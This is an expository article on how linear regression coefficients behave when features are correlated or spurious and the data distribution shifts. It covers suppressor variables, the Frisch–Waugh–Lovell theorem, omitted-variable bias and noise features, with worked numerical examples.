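# How linear regression coefficients hold up when features are spurious or correlated and the data distribution changes

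## What a regression coefficient is and what can change between training and use

Linear regression predicts one quantity, called the target, from a weighted sum of others, called features. The weights are the coefficients. In a model of house prices, the target could be the price, and the features could be floor area and number of rooms. Legendre and Gauss introduced least squares, the standard way of choosing the coefficients, in the 1800s. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) still lists linear regression among the most widely used statistical methods.

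An analyst fits the coefficients on training data and then uses them on other data, such as data from next year or another city. The coefficients still work if both datasets follow the same pattern. Otherwise, the accuracy of their predictions depends on how strongly the features correlate with one another and on whether some feature predicted the target in training through a relationship that no longer holds.

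### Variance, covariance and correlation

The variance of a feature is the average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Covariance depends on units, so floor area in square feet has a larger covariance with price than the same area in square metres. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances removes the units and gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

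Centring every feature and the target, which means subtracting the mean from each, simplifies the algebra. The model then needs no constant term, and Var(x) = E[x²] and Cov(x, y) = E[xy], where E is the average over the whole population. A standardised feature is a centred one divided by its standard deviation (the square root of the variance), so its variance is 1. The covariance of two standardised quantities is their correlation.

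Both measures capture only linear association. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives an example where y equals x² plus noise and x is uniform between −1 and 1. The covariance of x and y is exactly zero, even though x determines the mean of y.

### The least-squares formula

With a single feature x, least squares gives the coefficient Cov(x, y)/Var(x), which is the feature's simple coefficient. With p features x₁, …, xₚ, the prediction is bᵀx = b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ, and least squares sets the weights b to minimize the mean squared error E[(y − bᵀx)²].

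The solution follows from looking at the residual, e = y − bᵀx, which is the part of the target that the prediction misses. Suppose that for some choice of b the residual still has a nonzero covariance k with one of the features, xⱼ. Adding a small multiple t of that feature to the prediction changes the mean squared error to

E[(e − t xⱼ)²] = E[e²] − 2tk + t² Var(xⱼ).

At t = k/Var(xⱼ), this is k²/Var(xⱼ) lower than before. So the fit can still improve whenever the residual correlates with a feature, which means that at the best weights, β, the residual is uncorrelated with every feature.

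Let Σ be the p × p matrix that holds the covariances among the features (their variances sit on its diagonal), and let c be the list of covariances between each feature and the target. The covariance of the features with the residual is then c − Σβ. Setting it to zero gives

Σβ = c, and therefore β = Σ⁻¹c.

Statisticians call the equations on the left the normal equations. The second derivative of the mean squared error is 2Σ. When Σ has an inverse, 2Σ is positive definite, so β is the only minimum. Σ lacks an inverse only when one feature is an exact linear combination of others. *The Truth about Linear Regression* (Shalizi, 2024) gives the example of a model that includes both people's weight in pounds and their mass in kilograms.

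The formula for β holds whatever the true relation between the features and the target, and whether or not any variable is normally distributed. Shalizi describes the use of a linear function as "a choice, not a hypothesis". The formula guarantees only that the residual is uncorrelated with the features. The residual's average at a particular value of the features need not be zero, so a linear model can make large systematic mistakes. The model is misspecified when the target's true mean given the features is not a linear function of them. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that β still has a definite meaning in this case, because βᵀx is the linear function that best approximates the true mean on average over the features' own distribution.

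### Two features

For two standardised features with correlation ρ, the normal equations are

β₁ + ρβ₂ = c₁
ρβ₁ + β₂ = c₂.

Multiplying the second by ρ and subtracting it from the first removes β₂ and leaves (1 − ρ²)β₁ = c₁ − ρc₂. Hence

β₁ = (c₁ − ρc₂)/(1 − ρ²)
β₂ = (c₂ − ρc₁)/(1 − ρ²).

If the target is also standardised, c₁ and c₂ are correlations, and the three pairwise correlations determine both coefficients. *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* gives the formula in this form.

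For example, floor area and number of rooms might be predictors of price with c₁ = 0.6 and c₂ = 0.5. With ρ = 0, the denominators are 1 and the coefficients are 0.6 and 0.5, the same as the simple regression coefficients. With ρ = 0.8, which is probably closer to the value for real houses, the denominator is 0.36. The first coefficient becomes (0.6 − 0.4)/0.36 ≈ 0.56 and the second (0.5 − 0.48)/0.36 ≈ 0.06.

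The number of rooms correlates with price as strongly as before, but its coefficient has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.06 because correlated features alter each other's coefficients. A feature's coefficient in a model that also contains other features is called its multiple coefficient. The simple coefficient for the number of rooms is 0.5 in both cases, and only its multiple coefficient has changed.

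### Population coefficients and estimates

The β of the formula is a population coefficient. It comes from the true covariances, which an analyst could know only with unlimited data. In practice there are n observations, and the analyst puts sample averages in place of the true ones. With the features in a table X of n rows and the targets in a column y, the estimate is

β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

As the number of observations n grows, β̂ converges to β. According to Shalizi, it is enough that the observations are independent and that the covariances stay the same throughout. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that the typical gap between the predictions of the estimated and population models is at most proportional to √(p/n), where p is the number of features, so the bound depends on the number of observations per feature.

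When there are few observations per feature, the estimate can look far better than it is. Chernozhukov and colleagues use features and a target that are independent noise, so every population coefficient is zero. They compute R², the share of the target's variance that the fitted model explains in its training sample. R² is typically about 0.05 with twenty observations per feature, about 0.5 with two, and 1 with one.

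More data solves this problem but doesn't fix a mismatch between the training data and the data of use, because β̂ converges to the β of the distribution that produced the sample. Changes in the data are therefore easiest to study with population coefficients first, leaving sampling noise for later.

### Prediction and causation

Chernozhukov and colleagues call a coefficient a predictive effect, meaning the change in the *predicted* target when one feature goes up by a unit and the others stay fixed. It describes the prediction rule, and does not generally show what would happen if someone changed the feature. Shalizi's example is a survey of the cars in Pittsburgh that records each car's top speed over a week and how often its owner polishes it. The coefficient of polishing would almost certainly be positive, and would probably stay positive after the analyst added many other features,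 but nobody would conclude that polish makes cars faster. The regression supports a forecast that polished cars drawn from the same population will tend to be faster, but not a forecast of how polishing a car would change its speed.

Chernozhukov and colleagues collected the prices and sales ranks of 9,212 toy cars on Amazon and regressed a stand-in for log sales on log price. The 95% confidence interval for the slope ran from −0.008 to 0.050, which suggests that more expensive toys sell about as well as cheap ones, or slightly better. Raising a toy's price would probably still reduce its sales. Brand names and characters from television shows push up both price and sales, so the raw slope mixes their influence with that of price. After adjusting for brand, product subcategory, size and weight, the interval was −0.10 to −0.029. This model had 11,546 additional features, more than there were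 toys, so it needed methods beyond ordinary least squares. Both intervals can be correct, since they estimate coefficients in models with different features. Only the second plausibly estimates a causal effect, and Chernozhukov and colleagues stress that a causal reading rests on assumptions that no data can test.

### Core and spurious features

For a model used only for prediction, the important property of a feature is whether its relation to the target will last. A core feature has the same relation to the target in training and in use. A spurious feature predicts the target in training, but its relation to the target can change in use.

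Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, recount a much-repeated example of a model that learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most pictures of cows show pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so the model can do well by using the background, but it then mistakes a cow on sand for a camel. In a regression, one feature might measure the shape of the animal's back and another the share of green in the picture. Both correlate with "cow" in the training photographs, but the shape of the back is the core feature and the greenness is the spurious one.

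Not everyone uses "spurious" in this way. In statistics it usually means non-causal, as when two quantities correlate by chance or because a third influences both. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that only 12 (4%) used the word in a causal sense. The largest group, 44%, used it for correlations that fail to generalise to new data. Others used it for correlations that are irrelevant to the task (36%), that are socially harmful (28%), or that a human would not use (18%). Many papers mixed several of these meanings.

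Definitions can also be inconsistent within a single work. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes spurious correlations as tending to change when the data shift, but its formal definition requires a spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the target. The guide *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) calls a feature spurious if it correlates with the target but has no semantic meaning. Its example is the legend of a military tank detector that learned to recognise the weather, because the photographs with and without tanks were taken on days with different weather.

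The choice of definition matters in cases like one Bell and Wang describe. Tidal range correlates with night-time brightness because the phase of the moon affects both. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious. But it is very dependable, so under the definition by stability, night-time brightness is a core feature for predicting tides.

Defining spurious features by their instability also has a problem. Bell and Wang argue that no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, and that researchers rarely specify which new data they have in mind. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on how the model will be used. For example, greenness is a spurious feature for recognizing cows if the model will be used on images of cows in the desert, but it is useful if the model will only be used on images from the same pastures.

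### Two kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between training and use in the joint distribution of features and target. A prime marks quantities in use: Σ′ for the covariances among the features, c′ for their covariances with the target, and β′ = Σ′⁻¹c′ for the coefficients that would be best there. The model still predicts with β, the coefficients from training, and the difference between β and β′ can cause prediction error.

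Any joint distribution of features and target splits into two parts, the distribution of the features and the distribution of the target given the features. In a covariate shift, only the first part changes. When a price model fitted on city flats is used in the suburbs, the homes will have larger floor areas and more rooms, but a home with given features may still sell for the same range of prices. Both Σ and c will usually then differ from their training values, since the covariance of floor area with price depends on how much floor areas vary.

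The relation between features and target can change instead, as when all home prices rise by a fifth while the homes stay the same. Real shifts often combine both kinds of change.

Whether a shift changes only the distribution of the features or also their relation to y depends on which features the model includes. Shalizi constructs a target y that equals x + z plus a little noise, where x and z are standardised, normally distributed and correlated at 0.1, and then changes that correlation to −0.1. This is a pure covariate shift for a model with both features, because y still depends on x and z in the same way. But if the model contains only x, the relation changes, because the mean of y given x goes from 1.1x to 0.9x. The distribution of x stays the same, so an analyst who never recorded z could not detect the change by inspecting the new values of x.

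## When a coefficient depends only on its own feature's covariance with the target

The simple coefficient of a feature xⱼ is cⱼ/Σⱼⱼ, so the other features don't affect it. They usually do affect the multiple coefficient βⱼ, as floor area did for the number of rooms in the house-price example. The normal equations show exactly when the two coefficients are equal.

### The exact condition

Row j of Σβ = c is

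Σⱼ₁β₁ + Σⱼ₂β₂ + … + Σⱼₚβₚ = cⱼ.

Let rⱼ be the left-hand side without the feature's own term, Σⱼⱼβⱼ. Then

βⱼ = (cⱼ − rⱼ)/Σⱼⱼ,

and the multiple coefficient equals the simple one exactly when rⱼ = 0. The quantity rⱼ is the covariance between xⱼ and the part of the prediction that comes from the other features. If it is positive, the others already account for some of the covariance between xⱼ and the target, and βⱼ reflects only what remains.

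The simplest way to get rⱼ = 0 is for xⱼ to be uncorrelated with every other feature, since each Σⱼₖ in the sum is then zero. If all the features are uncorrelated with one another, Σ is diagonal and, as Shalizi points out, multiple regression splits into a sum of separate simple regressions.

A feature can also keep its simple coefficient when it correlates only with features whose own coefficients are zero. Suppose floor area has a covariance of 0.6 with price, the number of rooms has a covariance of 0.48 with price, and the two features have a correlation of 0.8. Then β₁ = (0.6 − 0.384)/0.36 = 0.6 and β₂ = (0.48 − 0.48)/0.36 = 0. Floor area keeps its simple coefficient despite the strong correlation, while the coefficient for the number of rooms falls from 0.48 to 0.

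With three or more features, nonzero terms in r₁ can cancel by accident. Suppose that floor area has a correlation of 0.3 with garden size and with distance from the city centre, and that garden size and distance are uncorrelated. If the multiple coefficients are 0.5 for floor area, 0.4 for garden size and −0.4 for distance, then r₁ = 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0, and the simple coefficient for floor area is also 0.5. A small change in the housing stock would break this equality. If the correlation between floor area and distance fell to 0.2 and the multiple coefficients stayed the same, the simple coefficient would rise to 0.54.

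The same condition applies to estimates. Features that are uncorrelated in the population almost always have a small correlation in a sample, so their estimated simple and multiple coefficients differ slightly. An experimenter who chooses the feature values can avoid this by making the columns of X exactly orthogonal.

### One target or every target

Analysts often use the same features to predict several targets. The condition rⱼ = 0 involves the coefficients, which depend on the target, so it can hold for one target and fail for another. In the earlier example, the number of rooms had a coefficient of zero for price. It could easily have a nonzero coefficient for heating costs, and floor area's coefficient would then no longer depend only on floor area's covariance with the target.

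The inverse matrix shows what it takes for the two coefficients to be equal for every target. Since β = Σ⁻¹c,

βⱼ = (Σ⁻¹)ⱼ₁c₁ + (Σ⁻¹)ⱼ₂c₂ + … + (Σ⁻¹)ⱼₚcₚ.

Any vector c can be the features' covariances with some target, because the target y = (Σ⁻¹c)ᵀx has those covariances. So βⱼ depends on cⱼ alone for every target only if every off-diagonal entry in row j of Σ⁻¹ is zero.

The coefficient of xⱼ depends only on that feature's covariance with the target when xⱼ is uncorrelated with all the other features, and only then. For any k ≠ j, the product of row j of Σ⁻¹ and column k of Σ is zero, because Σ⁻¹Σ is the identity matrix. If only the diagonal entry of the row is nonzero, this product is (Σ⁻¹)ⱼⱼΣⱼₖ. The diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹ are always positive, so Σⱼₖ = 0. Conversely, if xⱼ is uncorrelated with all the other features, rⱼ is zero whatever the coefficients are.

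### Single zeros in Σ⁻¹ and partial correlation

The entry (Σ⁻¹)ⱼₖ is how much βⱼ changes when cₖ rises by one unit and the other covariances stay fixed. If the entry is zero, βⱼ does not depend on cₖ.

The entry is closely related to the partial correlation of xⱼ and xₖ, the correlation that remains after removing what the other features explain. To compute it, an analyst regresses xⱼ and xₖ separately on all the remaining features and correlates the two residuals. The result equals

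−(Σ⁻¹)ⱼₖ / √((Σ⁻¹)ⱼⱼ(Σ⁻¹)ₖₖ),

so a zero entry in Σ⁻¹ means zero partial correlation.

Zero partial correlation is different from zero correlation. Take three standardised features where x₁ and x₂ correlate at 0.5, x₂ and x₃ correlate at 0.5, and x₁ and x₃ correlate at 0.25. The 0.25 is what the links through x₂ would produce by themselves (0.5 × 0.5), so the partial correlation of x₁ and x₃ is zero. The first coefficient is

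β₁ = (4/3)c₁ − (2/3)c₂.

It does not involve c₃, even though x₁ and x₃ correlate. If the correlation between x₁ and x₃ is 0 instead, and the other two stay at 0.5, the partial correlation is −1/3 and

β₁ = 1.5c₁ − c₂ + 0.5c₃.

Now β₁ depends on c₃ although x₁ and x₃ are uncorrelated. Two features can also be correlated without either one's coefficient depending on the other's covariance with the target. An analyst who wants to know which covariances affect a coefficient therefore has to look at Σ⁻¹ rather than the correlation matrix.

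A feature and the target also have a partial correlation. For two standardised features and a standardised target, *Linear Model and Extensions* gives the partial correlation of x₁ and y as

(c₁ − ρc₂) / √((1 − c₂²)(1 − ρ²)).

The partial correlation has the same numerator as the multiple coefficient β₁, so the two always have the same sign, which can be the opposite of the simple coefficient's. For example, if price had a correlation of 0.45 with the number of rooms and 0.6 with floor area, the coefficient for rooms would be (0.45 − 0.48)/0.36 ≈ −0.08.

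### The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem

Any multiple coefficient is also a simple coefficient, but of a different feature. Regress xⱼ on all the other features and let x̃ⱼ be the residual, the part of xⱼ that they do not linearly explain. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem is the identity

βⱼ = Cov(x̃ⱼ, y)/Var(x̃ⱼ).

To prove it, write the target as βⱼxⱼ, plus the other features times their coefficients, plus the residual e, and take the covariance of each part with x̃ⱼ. The other features contribute nothing, because x̃ⱼ is the residual of a regression on them and is therefore uncorrelated with each of them. The residual e contributes nothing either, since it is uncorrelated with every feature and x̃ⱼ is a linear combination of features. This leaves

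Cov(x̃ⱼ, y) = βⱼ Cov(x̃ⱼ, xⱼ).

xⱼ and x̃ⱼ differ by a combination of the other features, which is uncorrelated with x̃ⱼ, so Cov(x̃ⱼ, xⱼ) = Var(x̃ⱼ). This variance is positive whenever Σ is invertible, and dividing by it gives the theorem.

In the original house-price example, the part of floor area that the number of rooms does not explain is x₁ − 0.8x₂. Its variance is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, and its covariance with price is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives about 0.56, the same multiple regression coefficient as before.

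The theorem's name comes from economists' work on time trends. In the early 20th century, some economists estimating demand curves removed the time trend from each series before running a regression, while others added time as a feature. Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh proved in 1933 that both methods give the same coefficients, and Michael Lovell extended the result in 1963 from time trends to any set of features. Statisticians knew the result earlier, and *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) traces it to Udny Yule in 1907.

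An analyst can also replace the target with its residual from a regression on the other features without changing the coefficient. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) stresses that this step is optional, but that taking the residual of the feature is crucial. Regressing price on the number of rooms, and then the leftover price on the original floor area, gives 0.2 instead of 0.56. In general, using the residual of the target alone multiplies the correct coefficient by Var(x̃ⱼ)/Var(xⱼ), which is 0.36 here.

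People often describe a multiple regression coefficient as the effect of a feature with the others held constant. *Linear Model and Extensions* warns against taking this phrase too seriously, because the theorem is pure algebra and holds for any data. For example, computing x₁ − 0.8x₂ does not actually hold the number of rooms constant.

The theorem also suggests a way to make every coefficient depend only on its own feature's covariance with the target. The method keeps x₁, replaces x₂ with its residual after regression on x₁, replaces x₃ with its residual after regression on both x₁ and x₂, and so on. The new features are uncorrelated, so each one's coefficient is the same in simple and multiple regression, and together they give the same predictions as the original features. *Linear Model and Extensions* notes that the standard regression function in the statistical software R uses a version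 of this method to compute its estimates.

Most of the new features are mixtures of the original ones, and the mixtures depend on the order of the features and on the training covariances. For homes where floor area and rooms correlate at 0.8, the feature x₂ − 0.8x₁ is uncorrelated with x₁. If the correlation is 0.5 in the data on which the model is used, the covariance of the two is −0.3, and each coefficient no longer depends only on its own feature's covariance with the target.

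### A feature with no covariance and a large coefficient

It is tempting to assume that a feature unrelated to the target will get a coefficient of zero. A small example shows that this is wrong. Let s and n be independent signals with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is y = s, and the features are x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n. Then

- Var(x₁) = 2, Var(x₂) = 1 and Cov(x₁, x₂) = 1,
- c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.

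Solving the normal equations gives β₁ = 1 and β₂ = −1. The second feature is independent of the target, yet its coefficient is as large in magnitude as the first's, because subtracting x₂ from x₁ removes the noise and leaves exactly s, the target. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem gives the same answer, because the part of x₂ that x₁ does not explain is x₂ − x₁/2 = (n − s)/2, which correlates with the target.

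Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) credits the term to Conger (1974) and Friedman and Wall (2005). *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model can predict the disease better by adjusting blood pressure for age. Age therefore gets a nonzero coefficient, although age alone does not predict the disease.

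*cc-Shapley* (2026) connects suppression to collider bias, a problem known from causal inference. A collider is a variable that two others influence, as s and n influence x₁ here. The two causes are independent in the population but become dependent among cases with the same value of the collider. If x₁ is 2, for example, a high n means s must be low, and the coefficient of −1 describes this dependence.

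A suppressor helps only while it tracks the noise in the other feature. Suppose that after deployment x₂ keeps its variance but becomes independent of both s and n, perhaps because someone moved a sensor. The fitted model still predicts x₁ − x₂ = s + n − x₂, so its error is n − x₂ and its mean squared error is 2. Always predicting zero would give a mean squared error of only 1, the variance of the target.

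A model with x₁ alone has the coefficient 1/2 and predicts (s + n)/2. Its mean squared error is 0.5 in training and stays 0.5 in use, because the relation between x₁ and the target has not changed. Adding the suppressor therefore reduces the error from 0.5 to 0 in training but raises it from 0.5 to 2 in use.

Checking the features' covariances with the target would not reveal this failure, because they are (1, 0) both before and after the shift. Neither feature's variance changes either. Only the covariance between x₁ and x₂ changes, from 1 to 0, which moves the best coefficients from (1, −1) to (0.5, 0).

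### Reading weights in neuroimaging

Suppressors matter to neuroscientists who use linear models to predict what a person is perceiving or doing from recordings of brain activity. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) argue that a large weight on a sensor does not justify the common conclusion that the brain area near it is involved. One of their examples is essentially the one above, with the heartbeat as the noise that both channels record. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the tissue that should be removed.

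In another of their examples, average activity differs between two experimental conditions in channel x₁ but not in channel x₂. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁, and both weights are positive. Its output correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for x₁ alone and 0.04 for x₂ alone.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish a model's weights, which they call filters, from activation patterns, which show how strongly each channel expresses the signal that the model extracts. For a model with one output, the pattern is Σβ/Var(βᵀx). With least-squares coefficients, Σβ = c, so the pattern is proportional to the covariances with the target. Multiplying by Σ undoes Σ⁻¹'s adjustment for the other features. Weights and patterns are proportional only if the channels are uncorrelated (with equal variances), which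 Haufe and colleagues say hardly ever happens in real recordings.

They tested this with simulated data from 64 channels. Each of 100 datasets had 1,000 measurements that mixed a signal, a stronger distractor and random noise, with a new noise covariance for every dataset. They then correlated several candidate maps with the true signal pattern:

| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
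| Activation patterns and simple covariances | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Simple correlations | 0.87 |
| Weights with a penalty on squared size | 0.76 |
| Weights with a penalty on absolute size | 0.65 |
| Weights without a penalty | 0.44 |

Penalising large weights made the weight maps look more like the true pattern, but they all still had large values in a corner with no signal. Haufe and colleagues therefore conclude that regularisation doesn't solve the problem of interpretation, though it often helps prediction.

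The weights also varied much more across the 100 datasets than the patterns did. Haufe and colleagues report that, in practice, recordings from the same person in a single session can also produce considerably different weights but fairly stable patterns. The formula β = Σ⁻¹c predicts this when the signal stays the same but the noise changes, since the noise affects Σ but not c.

They suggest using this stability by combining a pattern from earlier data with the covariance matrix of new data. In the example with s and n, this means computing Σ′⁻¹c, which gives the correct coefficients for the new distribution, 0.5 and 0. The method requires no new measurements of the target, but it works only if the features' covariances with the target are the same in both datasets, and many shifts change those too.

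Covariances can also be a poor guide to which features a model needs. Choosing features by covariance would mean dropping x₂ from the example, even though the model needs it to predict perfectly in training. Covariance doesn't distinguish a feature that carries its own information from one that merely correlates with such a feature. Judged by covariance alone, rooms would look nearly as important as floor area in the earlier example, where rooms had a covariance of 0.48 with price but a coefficient of 0.

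A covariance can also miss a strong relation. *cc-Shapley* gives the example of a target that is the product of two independent coin flips. If the outcomes are coded as −1 and 1, each flip has zero covariance with the product, although the two together determine it. Both coefficients in a linear regression on both flips are then zero as well. If the outcomes were coded as 0 and 1, each covariance would be 1/8 instead.

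### Uncorrelated features that are not independent

Uncorrelated features have the same coefficients in simple and multiple regression, but they can still be dependent. Let x₁ be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, let x₂ = x₁² − 1, and let the target be y = x₁ + x₁². Then x₁ determines x₂ exactly, yet Cov(x₁, x₂) = E[x₁³] − E[x₁] = 0 because the distribution of x₁ is symmetric around 0.

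The features have variances 1 and 2, and their covariances with the target are also 1 and 2, so both coefficients are 1 in the simple regressions and in the multiple regression. x₂ gets this coefficient even though it contains no information about the target that x₁ lacks, because a linear model with x₁ alone cannot represent x₁², and x₂ supplies that term. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem uses the part of a feature that the others do not *linearly* explain, which here is all of x₂.

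If x₂ is computed from x₁, the model with both features is exact for every distribution of x₁, but the simple coefficient of x₁ can change with that distribution. When the mean of x₁ moves from 0 to 1, its covariance with x₂ rises from 0 to 2 and its simple coefficient rises from 1 to 3, while its multiple coefficient stays at 1. The two coefficients were equal in training only because x₁ was symmetric around zero.

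The model is more vulnerable if x₂ is a separate measurement that happened to equal x₁² − 1 in the training data. If x₂ keeps its variance of 2 in use but becomes independent of x₁, the fitted model's mean squared error is 4, more than the target's variance of 3. A model with x₁ alone would have an error of 2 both in training and in use. Here x₂ is a spurious feature, and its lack of correlation with x₁ in training did not keep its coefficient at zero.

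Either of two conditions would have prevented this. If x₂ had been independent of x₁ in training, and the target had depended only on x₁ and unrelated noise, x₂ would have had zero covariance with both x₁ and the target, and so a coefficient of zero. Its coefficient would also have been zero if the target's mean had been a linear function of x₁ alone, however strongly x₁ and x₂ correlated, because x₁ would have left nothing for x₂ to predict. When neither condition holds, reweighting the training samples until the features are uncorrelated is not enough, since x₁ and x₂ were uncorrelated from the start here and x₂ still had a nonzero coefficient.

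## How adding a spurious feature changes the other coefficients

Adding a spurious feature can change the coefficients of all the core features, even if their relation to the target stays the same. The normal equations give the exact size of each change.

### The update formula

Let x be the vector of core features, Σ its covariance matrix, and c the vector of its covariances with the target. Regressing the target on x alone gives the coefficients b = Σ⁻¹c. Let s be the spurious feature and d the vector of its covariances with x. Regressing s on x gives the coefficients δ = Σ⁻¹d, and the residual s̃ = s − δᵀx is the part of s that x does not linearly explain.

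Now add s to the model. Call its coefficient γ and the new coefficients of the core features a. The normal equations for the core features are

Σa + γd = c,

and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives

a = b − γδ.

The remaining normal equation, the one for s, is dᵀa + γVar(s) = Cov(s, y). Putting b − γδ in place of a and collecting the terms in γ gives

γ = Cov(s, e)/Var(s̃),

where e = y − bᵀx is the residual of the model without s. A spurious feature therefore gets a nonzero coefficient exactly when it correlates with the part of the target that the core features miss.

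In the original house-price example, floor area has a coefficient of 0.6 when it is the only feature. Adding the number of rooms, with δ = 0.8 and γ ≈ 0.056, lowers it to 0.6 − 0.056 × 0.8 ≈ 0.56, as before. The same formula holds exactly for estimates from a sample, with b̂, γ̂ and δ̂ in place of the population values.

The coefficient of a core feature xⱼ changes by −γδⱼ, so it stays the same only if γ or δⱼ is zero. All the core coefficients stay the same if adding s to the core features doesn't improve the linear prediction (γ = 0) or if s is uncorrelated with all of them (δ = 0).

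A core feature can correlate with s and still keep its coefficient when s is added, because δⱼ is a multiple regression coefficient. Suppose a home's heating bill equals 0.7 times its floor area plus independent noise, and floor area and number of rooms correlate at 0.8. The number of rooms has a covariance of 0.56 with the bill, but its δ is zero. Adding the bill to a model with both features can change the coefficient of floor area but not that of the number of rooms.

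Adding a feature can also increase another feature's coefficient. In the suppressor example, x₁ = s + n had a coefficient of 1/2 by itself. Adding n, with δ = 1/2 and γ = −1, raised that coefficient to 1.

Substituting the formula into the new prediction gives aᵀx + γs = bᵀx + γs̃. The larger model's prediction is the old prediction plus a multiple of s̃, which lowers the mean squared error in training by γ²Var(s̃). Least squares includes this term whenever it lowers the training error, whether or not the correlation behind it will last.

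### Omitted-variable bias read backwards

Econometricians usually write the formula as b = a + γδ and use it when a feature is missing. They want a, the coefficients of a model that includes s, but have no data on s and can only estimate b. The difference γδ is the omitted-variable bias. It is nonzero only if the missing feature has a nonzero coefficient and correlates with the included ones.

In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) study when adding a feature brings another feature's coefficient closer to its causal effect. A feature added for this purpose is called a control. In the simplest case, s influences both x and y, and all three are standardised. The simple coefficient of x is then its causal effect plus γδ, the product of the effects of s on x and on y. Adding s removes γδ and leaves the causal effect.

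When s is spurious, the analyst may want b, and γδ is the distortion from including s. The algebra is the same in both cases and does not determine which set of coefficients will hold up when the data distribution changes.

In Shalizi's example of a covariate shift, the coefficient of x changed from 1.1 to 0.9 when x was the only feature, but it stays the same when z is also in the model. Here γ = 1 and δ equals the correlation between x and z, which changes from 0.1 to −0.1, so the coefficient of x is 1.1 − 0.1 = 1 before the shift and 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 after it.

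An analyst who cannot measure z might still benefit from keeping a feature that tracks it, even if that feature has no causal effect on the target. *When Shift Happens* (2026) describes recent experiments in which models performed better under distribution shifts when they used all available features, including non-causal ones. It attributes this to hidden confounding, in which unmeasured variables affect both the features and the target.

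### Unrelated noise

If s is pure noise, unrelated to the core features and the target, then δ and γ are both zero. Adding it changes nothing in the population and is also harmless in causal terms.

In a sample, however, noise features have small accidental correlations with the target, and least squares fits them. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, gives the cost for centred Gaussian features when the model is correctly specified and the target has noise of variance σ². The expected excess error with p features and n observations is

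σ²p/(n − p − 1).

The formula follows from writing the excess error as (β̂ − β)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β), where Σ now covers all p features. For a given table of features X, the estimates have covariance matrix σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, so the expected excess error is σ² times the trace of Σ(XᵀX)⁻¹. For centred Gaussian features, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ over samples is Σ⁻¹/(n − p − 1). The trace of the p × p identity matrix is p, so the expected excess error averaged over samples is σ²p/(n − p − 1).

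With 100 observations and 5 core features, the expected excess error is 0.05σ². Adding 45 noise features raises it to 1.02σ², so the total error roughly doubles, from 1.05σ² to 2.02σ². Adding 85 noise features instead would raise the excess error to 10σ².

Most of the excess error comes from the coefficients of the noise features. If all the features are standardised and uncorrelated, each estimated coefficient has variance σ²/(n − p − 1). With 50 features, the 5 core coefficients contribute about 0.10σ² to the excess error and the 45 noise coefficients about 0.92σ². Adding the noise features raises the standard error of a core coefficient only from about 0.10σ to 0.14σ.

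Features with a different distribution would not help much. Mourtada proves that no method can guarantee an expected excess error below σ²p/(n − p + 1) for all possible true coefficients, whatever the distribution of the features. For n = 100 and p = 50, this bound is 0.98σ². An analyst who knew which 45 features were noise could drop them and bring the error back to 0.05σ².

If a feature influences the target but is independent of the core features, γ is nonzero and δ is zero, so adding the feature improves the predictions without changing the core coefficients. Cinelli and colleagues classify such a feature as a neutral control because it introduces no bias, and note that it can make the estimated effect of x more precise.

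### A redundant proxy of a core feature

Many spurious features correlate with the target only because they correlate with a core feature. Suppose price and the heating bill each equal a multiple of floor area plus separate noise. Once the model includes floor area, the rest of price is noise unrelated to the bill. So γ = 0 and floor area keeps its coefficient, as in the earlier example where the number of rooms had a coefficient of 0.

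*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies this case with many features. In its example of a boat photograph, the boat is the core part of the input and the blue background is the spurious part. The two parts are correlated, but the target depends only on the core part.

One way to measure how much a model relies on the background is to keep the background, replace the boat with an unrelated object, and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original target. For a linear model with one spurious feature, this equals γCov(s, y), where γ is the coefficient of the spurious feature s and y is the target. Its expected value is provably zero for ordinary least squares when the target is a linear function of the core features plus noise. This is because the true coefficients of the spurious features are zero, and the estimated coefficients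 equal the true ones plus a noise term that averages to zero. With a penalty on large coefficients, the result no longer holds, and the spurious feature gets some weight.

The result depends on the linear model being correct. Otherwise, a feature that adds no information can still get a nonzero coefficient, as x₂ = x₁² − 1 did in the earlier example.

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, consider a spurious feature that is an exact linear combination of the core features, so s̃ is zero and the formula for γ becomes 0/0. Any value of γ then gives the same predictions, as long as the core coefficients are b − γδ. The training data therefore do not determine γ, and its value depends on the fitting method.

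Cinelli and colleagues class a redundant proxy as neutral for estimating a causal effect, whether the proxy influences x or x influences the proxy. They use the second case to reject the common advice never to control for anything x affects. Controlling for the proxy can still make the estimate less precise, because it leaves less independent variation in x.

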